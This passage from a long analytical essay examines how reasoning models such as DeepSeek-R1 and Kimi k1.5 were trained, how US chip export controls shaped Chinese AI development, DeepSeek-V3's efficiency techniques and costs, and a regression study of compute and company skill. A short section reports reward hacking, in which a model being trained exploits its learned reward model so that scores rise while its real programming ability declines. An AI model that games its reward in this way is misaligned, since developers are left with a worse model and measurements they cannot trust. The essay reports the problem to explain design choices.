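Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how much one lucky answer can distort the model. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1.73, the first term stops growing once the answer has become 20% more probable. The last term penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 and, in the first stage of R1's training, a much looser ε of 10, because tighter limits cut off learning for too many words.

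The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second neural network about as large as the model being trained. This value model reads a partly written answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will earn. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) saves that memory and computing by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same question instead. GRPO doesn't clearly train models better. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

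### Ingredients published before o1

DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a February 2024 paper on a small mathematics model, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Reinforcement learning modestly raised that model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The recipe lacked several parts of the one later used for R1. The rewards came from a learned reward model instead of a simple check of the answer, and the model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for R1's base model.

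Most of the other parts were public as well. OpenAI had published PPO in 2017. Google researchers showed in early 2022 that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, which further trains a model on its own reasoning chains, using those that end in a correct answer. This is close to the four steps above, except that STaR learns only from successes. In February 2024, researchers at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that simple reinforcement learning without a value model worked at least as well as PPO for tuning language models. In August 2024, researchers at Berkeley and Google DeepMind found that using more computing when a model answers could sometimes improve its performance more than adding parameters.

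Some of this research took a different approach. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers including Hunter Lightman, who later worked on o1, paid people to mark about 800,000 reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then trained a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of only its result. *DeepSeekMath* also reported experiments with process rewards. A reader of OpenAI's papers in September 2024 could reasonably have guessed that o1 depended on such rewards, and OpenAI has never said whether it did.

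### R1 and Kimi k1.5 compared

DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day and their papers in the same week, so neither team could have taken its method from the other's paper. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an AIME score of 77.5%, two points below that of DeepSeek's R1.

Both teams rejected tree search, value models and process reward models, for similar reasons. DeepSeek found tree search impractical because a text has far more possible continuations than a game of chess, and because the value model needed to guide the search was hard to train. Du and colleagues argued that a model with a long enough context (the amount of text it can take into account at once) can search within a single chain of thought by trying an idea, detecting that it fails and going back. The failed attempt stays in the text, so the model can learn from it.

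DeepSeek and Du et al. object to value models for almost the same reason. DeepSeek points out that a long chain may later revise or contradict its beginning, so nobody can predict the final reward from the first part. Du et al. argue that a perfect value model would punish a wrong step even when the model being trained goes on to recover, although that model needs practice in recovering from errors.

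DeepSeek gives three reasons against process reward models. The steps of general reasoning are hard to separate, the correctness of each step is hard to judge, and a model in training learns to exploit whatever judge scores it. DeepSeek had seen this with a reward model for helpful answers, where the measured reward kept rising while the trained model got worse at programming. DeepSeek knew process reward models well when it dropped them, since an earlier study of them was led by Peiyi Wang, one of the two researchers whom the paper credits with showing that rewards for correct results produce long chains of thought.

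The details of the training differ much more:

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of reasoning training | R1-Zero: none. R1: a few thousand examples, mostly rewritten from R1-Zero's output | Examples of long worked solutions that show planning, checking and exploration |
| Algorithm | GRPO | A form of online mirror descent |
| Scale of the advantage | Reward minus group mean, divided by the standard deviation | Reward minus group mean |
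| Length of answers | No reward or penalty | Bonus for short correct answers, penalty for long ones |
| Multiple-choice questions | About 22,000 in science | Left out, because a model can guess the answer |
| Mathematical proofs | Left out | Left out |

Online mirror descent is a general method for improving a decision rule in small steps. At each step it looks for the new model with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty τ times its distance from the current model. Du and colleagues turned this into a rule for each answer, which moves the new probability towards

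new probability ≈ old probability × e^((reward − group mean) ÷ τ)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and τ is set to 1 for illustration, the target is about 2.1 times the old probability (e^0.75) for a correct answer and about 0.78 times (e^(−0.25)) for a wrong one.

Since Kimi's rule does not divide by the standard deviation, the two algorithms weight questions differently.

| Correct answers out of 16 | GRPO, each correct answer | GRPO, each wrong answer | Kimi k1.5, each correct answer | Kimi k1.5, each wrong answer |
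|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

When a model solves a hard question once in 16 attempts, GRPO gives that success almost four times the weight of a success on a question the model solves half the time, while Kimi's rule gives it less than twice the weight. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns relatively more from questions it nearly always fails or nearly always solves. But both algorithms start by comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average, which was GRPO's main novelty in early 2024.

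DeepSeek and Moonshot treated answer length differently because they had different aims. DeepSeek wanted answers to grow longer and worried that the way PPO penalises drift would limit their length. It later acknowledged that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. Moonshot, which had built its business on long documents and knew what long outputs cost, rewarded short answers during training.

The two companies also did some of the practical work in similar ways. To check programs, both needed test cases that the contest websites don't publish, and both had a language model write code to generate them. They then threw out bad test cases by running solutions known to be correct. Neither could have learned this from a paper on o1, because OpenAI had not published one. The method is obvious to anyone who has thousands of programming problems and a capable language model.

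### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, including its base model. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guess, is 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning added little compute. If the reinforcement learning used a lot of compute, the true figure is higher.

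DeepSeek's figures show that reasoning training can be a small part of a model's total computation. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours. Training R1 as well and preparing its examples brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed, that is about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly 3% of R1's total. These figures leave out failed runs and earlier experiments on smaller models.

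Because a reasoning training run can take as little as eight days, a short lag does not prove that a company was working on reasoning before o1 was announced. A company that already has a good base model can skip the months of pretraining and add reasoning much faster. DeepSeek and Alibaba both had one in September 2024, and their ten or eleven weeks left time for experiments and a training run, even if they started work on reasoning the day o1 was announced.

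The method depended heavily on the base model. In early experiments, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores hardly improved and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. Reasoning models spread quickly in part because several companies had already built strong enough base models in the race to match GPT-4.

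### A response to o1, or the same idea at the same time?

Most of the evidence suggests that other developers were responding to o1 and drawing on the same published research. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, describes o1 as the pioneer of the approach that R1 and Kimi k1.5 then used. The timing fits, since no developer other than OpenAI had released a reasoning model of this kind before September 2024, and four had by the following January. Du and colleagues cite o1's announcement when they set out their own approach.

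Flood Sung, who worked on Kimi k1.5, gave a more direct account after its release. A colleague had shown with small models, more than a year earlier, that long chains of thought worked. Moonshot had put the idea aside because long outputs were expensive, and took it up again after OpenAI released o1. This is a clear example of the existence-proof effect, since Moonshot already had the method and learned from o1 that it was worth the expense. The same news may have given DeepSeek a reason to repeat its failed small-model experiment at 40 times the size, but DeepSeek hasn't explained why it persisted.

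One experiment suggests that DeepSeek may have developed its reasoning method independently. In a later, expanded version of its paper, DeepSeek reports applying reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, while Alibaba's own tuned version solved 7.9%. DeepSeek chose the model because it was older than o1 and could not have learned any reasoning from it. The wording leaves open whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1 came out. If it did, DeepSeek had found the central result independently of OpenAI. If it ran the experiment later, the result shows only that the method works without any text from o1. The base model for R1 provides weaker evidence, because its web data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

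The race may also have started before September 2024. Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which became o1, and rumours about its predecessor had circulated since November 2023. Moonshot announced k0-math, a mathematics model with long reasoning, on 16 November 2024, four days before DeepSeek's preview. Work announced by mid-November could have begun in response to the rumours.

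DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have converged most independently in how they simplified the method. OpenAI's published work had pointed towards step-by-step rewards, and the comparison with AlphaGo had pointed towards tree search. Both teams separately arrived at a plainer method, though they used different algorithms and treated length differently, probably because the alternatives failed for everyone who tried them at scale. OpenAI may also have helped. Soon after o1's release, its staff told users online that o1 was a single model writing a long chain of thought, not a system of several parts, which made tree search a less likely explanation.

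After January 2025 the explanation changes, because R1's paper had made a working recipe public. *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes the popularity of GRPO to its efficiency and to R1's success. Mistral used a modified GRPO for Magistral and credited the source. It trained the larger version without any reasoning text from other companies' models, and reported an AIME score of 73.6%, almost exactly what OpenAI had announced for o1 nine months earlier. Magistral is the clearest case in this history of a developer catching up through a published method. Google, xAI and Anthropic published almost nothing about how they trained their reasoning models, so the similarity between methods is established only for the companies that described theirs.

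### The 2025 mathematics olympiad

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours for six problems. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its model's.

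A year earlier, Google DeepMind's specialised systems had scored 28 points, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The progress since then was real, but the matching dates and scores are less of a coincidence than they look. The olympiad takes place once a year, so any two developers who were ready by July would have announced in the same week, even if one had been ready months before the other. The scores were also likely to match, because any model that could solve the first five problems but not the sixth would score 35, whatever its method. Both models solved the first five completely and got no points for the sixth, which only six of the 630 students solved in full.

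Proofs also pose a problem that the January 2025 recipe did not solve. A program can compare a final number with the right answer, but it can't as easily check an argument in ordinary language, so DeepSeek and Moonshot had both left proofs out. OpenAI credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using computing power while the model answers. Google said that its model explored several solutions in parallel and that it had trained the model on a collection of good proofs. Neither company explained how it rewarded a correct proof.

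DeepSeek published one method for training a model to write proofs in November 2025, four months after the olympiad. Its open-weight model DeepSeekMath-V2 also solved five of the six problems, for the same 35 points, though the problems and solutions had been public since July. DeepSeek had trained a second model to grade proofs and a third to check the grader's criticisms, and used the grades as rewards. In January the company had warned against learned judges because models exploit them, but it went back to one for this task because a program could not check the answers.

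## Export controls as a natural experiment: efficiency under a chip shortage

The first companies to follow OpenAI's o1 were Chinese, and American rules kept Nvidia's best chips from them. Those rules come close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition for one group but not another, so researchers can compare the two. From October 2022, Chinese developers had less access to advanced chips than American or European developers, but they could still use the same web text, research papers and free software.

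The best Chinese model trailed the American frontier by 14 months in May 2024 and by about eight at the end of 2025. If access to chips were all that kept rivals level, that gap should have steadily widened. Either the chips reached Chinese developers despite the export controls, or the developers got more capability out of each chip, or something else, such as training on rivals' outputs, made up for the shortage.

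### The controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required licences to export chips like Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, along with some equipment for making advanced chips. BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that China wanted such chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

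The rule applied only to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and left the computing speed alone. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay below the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, later warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that still enabled AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

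BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by restricting the A800 and H800, and it also blacklisted 13 more Chinese companies (Caixin Global, *Export Restriction Timeline*, 2025). The new rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 regardless of its connection speed.

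The table lists the main steps. Most entries up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a history written for Congress.

| Date | American action | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the A100 and H100 | Nvidia offers the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023, in force 17 November | Licences for the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
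| 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers find it harder to make substitutes |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered rented computing | Little, because the next administration dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government | Sales can resume, but the Chinese government raises security concerns |
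| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips up to the level of the H200 | Some purchases of a stronger chip become possible |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting abroad becomes harder |

The restriction therefore did not tighten steadily. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links the 2025 reversals to tariff negotiations. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of its sales to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment.

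### Routes around the shortage

Chinese companies had about a year to buy H800s legally, and they could keep using the chips after the ban. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s in late 2024, about a year into the ban. When a commenter asked BIS for longer notice before new rules, the agency replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Nvidia had also accepted a condition from Chinese antitrust regulators in 2020 that let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

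Chips designed for the Chinese market were a second source of computing power. The H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, which makes it better suited to running a finished model than to training one. A company that serves its users with H20s can keep its better chips for research.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed reports by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. The United States had never allowed H100 sales to China, so Amodei reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls. American officials also say that DeepSeek V4 was trained on smuggled chips from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Chris McGuire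 of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the V4 paper does not name its training chips, although the V3 paper did.

The largest gap in the controls was renting. They restricted shipments of chips, but a company in China could train a model on rented chips that stayed in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes how Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, provided Chinese companies with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips into China, and a criminal investigation is under way.

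The legality of such rentals is disputed. The October 2023 rule already covered companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated, but the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had left doubt about which requirements still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that guidance of 31 May 2026 removed the doubt about subsidiaries abroad. In the same guidance, however, BIS (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they did not have to stop existing services, and renting continued.

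Because of these routes, nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how many chips each one could use. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the shortage was, which they would need to know to treat the export controls as a natural experiment.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024 and trained on 2,048 H800s, is the best-documented case of a strong model built under the controls. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), most of them engineers at the company, write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. This is direct testimony that the controls limited the size of one cluster, regardless of what other chips the company had.

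**Mixture of experts.** An ordinary, "dense" transformer uses every weight to process every token. V3 instead divides much of each layer into 256 small networks called experts. A routing step sends each token to the eight experts that score highest for it, plus one expert that all tokens share. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on each token.

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | Training operations per token |
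|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 155 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion |
| Qwen 72B (dense) | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion |

The last column roughly follows the rule that training takes six operations per active weight per token. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each, so its pretraining took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Llama 3.1 405B needed ten times as many.

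Experts are hard to train because the router tends to favour a few of them and leave the rest idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek (2024), in its technical report on V3, describes another solution. Each expert i has a score s_i for a token and an adjustable bias b_i, and the router picks the eight experts with the highest

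s_i + b_i

After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, while the original score s_i still determines how much each chosen expert contributes, so balancing the load interferes less with what the model learns.

**Compressed attention memory.** When a transformer writes text, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token in every layer: a key, which later tokens use to decide whether that token is relevant, and a value, the information they then retrieve. V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that use 128 numbers apiece. Stored in full at two bytes per number, the keys and values would take

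2 × 128 × 128 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 4 million bytes per token

For each token, multi-head latent attention stores a compressed list of 512 numbers per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. It stores another 64 numbers per layer to record position. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, the memory falls to (512 + 64) × 61 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, which saves memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values, needs 516,000.

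This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it explains little of V3's low pretraining cost. It matters more for reasoning models, because they generate huge numbers of long answers during reinforcement learning.

**Low-precision arithmetic.** Most developers trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory and in theory let the chip work twice as fast. An 8-bit format can represent so few values that one unusually large number can force the rest to be rounded badly. DeepSeek therefore scaled numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects the rounding only in its own group.

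The H800 also keeps too few digits when it adds up 8-bit products, which produced errors of up to nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. On two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

**Slower links.** V3's experts are spread across many chips, so each token's data must travel between them. DeepSeek estimated that communication between servers would otherwise take about as long as the computation itself. The H800 makes this worse because the links between the eight chips in a server run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with the H100's 900. Zhao and colleagues describe several remedies:

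- V3 sends each token to experts on at most four servers. The data crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster internal links then pass it to the right chips.
- A scheduling method called DualPipe runs two batches of data through the model in opposite directions. While the chips compute on one part, data for another part is in transit, which hides most of the waiting.
- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting a single calculation across chips, because it depends heavily on the links that the H800 lacks.
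- The engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data. This gave up about 15% of them to keep the rest busy.

The mixture-of-experts design accounts for most of the saving in operations. The 8-bit arithmetic could at most have doubled the speed of the calculations that used it, and the communication methods saved time that the chips would otherwise have lost. Nobody can say precisely how much each technique saved, because DeepSeek did not train full-size versions of V3 with each one removed in turn, which would have cost too much.

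### The $5.6 million figure

V3 became famous for its price. DeepSeek counted three stages of training:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the text length it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first line is consistent with the size of the cluster. It would take 2,048 chips running without a break 54 days to complete 2,664,000 chip-hours, which matches DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months.

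The total is the rental price of one successful run. DeepSeek says it leaves out earlier research and trial runs on the design, algorithms and data. That work could be expensive. To test 8-bit arithmetic, for example, the company trained a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. If both versions were trained on the full trillion tokens, the comparison took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 8% as many as V3's pretraining.

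Other costs do not appear in the table either:

- The chips themselves. Amodei put the value of 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, V3's cluster cost about $41 million before the network and building.
- Salaries, the collection of data, and the computing needed to serve users.
- The training of a model from the R1 series, whose reasoning text DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

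If the final run took 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research computing, the range that Denain and Wu found at other developers, the research computing behind V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million. That is still modest for a model close to the frontier, but it is several times the $5.6 million in the headlines, which covers only the final run and so isn't comparable to an American company's whole budget.

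### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to use limited computing more efficiently. Economists call this induced innovation, in which the scarcity of an input makes people look harder for ways to use less of it. This could apply to AI because, according to Epoch AI, a company short of compute has a strong incentive to gamble on unusual designs that might save a lot of it, whereas the leaders train models so large that a failed gamble would be very expensive.

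Amodei answered the same week that V3 was an expected point on an existing trend. Better methods and hardware make a given level of capability cheaper every year, and he guessed that the cost had been falling about fourfold annually. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by an amount equivalent to a factor of two in training cost. The expected cost of V3 is then

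expected cost = cost of the older model ÷ (yearly fall × quality difference)

With a fourfold fall in training costs and a further factor of two for V3's lower quality, V3 should have cost an eighth as much as Sonnet. Its $5.6 million cost is on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's expected cost was only $3.75 million, which is why Amodei called it "on-trend at best".

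Whether DeepSeek beat the trend depends on which trend is assumed. In 2020, Amodei's team at OpenAI estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, and if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $8.9 million, so DeepSeek beat the trend. Amodei thinks that progress has sped up since 2020 and that the older figure leaves out some gains. This is plausible, but his fourfold figure is still a guess. He also runs a competitor and had publicly called for stricter controls a few weeks earlier. But he knows what Sonnet cost, so his figure for it is better evidence than any outsider's estimate.

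The history of V3's techniques provides evidence independent of the trend. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts in language transformers to Google's GShard in 2020, two years before the controls and at one of the companies with the most computing power in the world. Mistral used the design for Mixtral in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek published its own version. Mistral had less money than Google but faced no export controls, so an ordinary start-up budget was enough incentive to adopt the design.

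Nvidia's chips already supported 8-bit training before V3. Zhao and colleagues say only that no open large model had used it, and closed developers don't publish enough to show whether they had used it earlier. DeepSeek invented compressed attention, and Amodei praised the company's work on it as genuinely innovative. Only the measures against slow links address the specific restriction on the H800, and some of them would help on an H100 too. For instance, limiting each token to four servers relieves the network between servers, which the controls did not slow down.

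Scarcity alone did not produce efficiency, since Chinese companies under the same export controls did not all become efficient at about the same time. DeepSeek-V2 reached about the same class as Zhipu's GLM-4 with less than a tenth of the compute. Differences between the two companies' methods and engineers mattered more here than the chip rules they shared.

The comparison with Meta supports the view that the chip shortage pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency. Meta had enough chips to spend ten times V3's compute on a dense design that was easier to train reliably, and DeepSeek did not. But Meta was not typical of American developers. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet before V3, at a far lower cost than Llama's compute would suggest, and by Amodei's account it was better than V3 at practical programming. Epoch AI also notes that the companies with the most compute produced most of the field's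 major innovations, including the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, partly because testing new ideas takes a lot of compute.

The chip shortage probably influenced which problems DeepSeek worked on, but there is only weak evidence that it made Chinese developers more efficient than they would have been with more chips.

Amodei argued that the controls were working, but also that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than its American rivals, with a chip fleet perhaps two or three times smaller. These claims are in tension, though both can be true if the controls matter mainly at larger scales. He expected the leading models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought a country could hide a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips but not a hundred billion. V3 cannot show whether the controls work at that scale, because its training used only about two thousand chips.

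### The second test in 2026

The first sign of a tighter limit came in April 2026, when DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, and said it lacked the chips to offer the larger version to most customers. The shortage appeared in serving the model, which needs more hardware with every new user, rather than in training it. McGuire thinks V4's more efficient attention design shows Chinese developers keeping pace with gains that closed American laboratories were also making. That supports Amodei's view that DeepSeek is following a common trend.

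The American government then moved to restrict renting. On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that its announcement says is meant to stop companies evading the controls through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to a law firm's analysis, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from 19 November exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, at one site or several linked ones. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some American buyers.

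At 15,800 TPP per chip, the limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H800s. DeepSeek-V3's cluster was 2.7 times that size, so a Chinese company that rented just under the limit would need about 146 days to repeat V3's pretraining instead of 54, and newer models are much larger.

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported delays, citing people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights. Moonshot expected its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it lost all access to overseas computing.

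The new rule can't have caused much of Z.ai's delay, since it had been in force for only seven days. Data centres that already served Chinese companies also had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective measures against distillation, and expected the computing rule to push the release into 2027. Moonshot's longer interval was a worst-case forecast. Neither report yet measures the effect of losing overseas chips.

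Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, it will be a better example of efficiency under pressure than V3, though Z.ai must have started work on it before the November rule.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that rented computing matters because China's own supply is small. In November 2026 it estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, though this compares two sites, not two countries. For the earlier period, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between the best American and Chinese models had grown, but not dramatically. It guessed that the gap in capability had hardly changed because the gap in total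 computing had hardly changed. On that reading, Chinese developers kept up before 2026 largely because the controls let enough chips through.

In late 2026, American companies tightened their defences against distillation just as the American government limited access to rented chips. If a Chinese developer slows down in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was the loss of distillation, rented chips or both. The Chinese government has also discouraged some purchases of Nvidia chips, which reduces supply for reasons unrelated to American policy. It would be most useful to compare companies that depend on overseas data centres, as Moonshot does, with any that have enough chips at home. Both groups face the same limits on distillation, but only the first should slow down further when the licences fall due in February.

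## Regression studies: compute, shared progress and company skill

The comparison of Chinese and American developers is based on a few companies that differ in their chips, staff and methods. A regression can estimate the effect of each factor if there are enough models in which the factors vary independently. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimated how much of each model's score came from training compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from skill specific to one company.

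### The equation

Mertens and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and corrected them for lucky guesses. For model i, released in period t by developer j, the equation is

ln(y_i ÷ (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

The left side is the log-odds of the score y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a score of 88% has log-odds of 2. The terms on the right are:

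- **Constant (β₀).** This is the same for every model.
- **Compute (β × log₁₀ c).** Training compute c is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.
- **Period (δ_t).** Every model released in the same period gets the same amount, whoever made it. There are three periods, ending in September 2023, June 2024 and March 2025, and the first is the baseline. This term measures shared progress.
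- **Developer (ν_j).** Every model from the same company gets the same amount. Ten companies have their own terms, and all are measured against a group of small developers. This is the "secret sauce".
- **Leftover (ε_i).** This is how far a model's score lies above or below what the other terms predict.

A period or company term can be converted into the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect:

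compute factor = 10^(δ ÷ β)

The term for the last period is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score as a similar developer in the last period.

### Compute at the frontier, skill below it

Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Scale accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They did the same for the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15%. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds from the earlier model to the later one.

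| Term | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Leftover | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The increase in compute more than explains the rise in the best score, because GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Below the frontier, a small model matched an older one with a fiftieth of the compute. Company skill and shared progress contributed about equally to that reduction.

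The 5,000-fold increase is measured from Llama 2, a follower's model. GPT-4 also came out in the first period and was well ahead of it. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, as Epoch AI estimates, compute at the frontier rose only about 190-fold.

Scale is less dominant across all 809 models. Compute explains 32% of the differences in score, or 45% among the major developers. Company terms explain 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is unexplained, a share as large as that for compute. After allowing for company, period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

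The company terms convert to the following factors. The standard error measures each term's uncertainty, and a term smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be zero.

| Company | Term | Standard error | Compute efficiency relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 62 times |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 61 times |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 times |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 times |
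| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 9 times |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7 times |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6 times |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 5 times |
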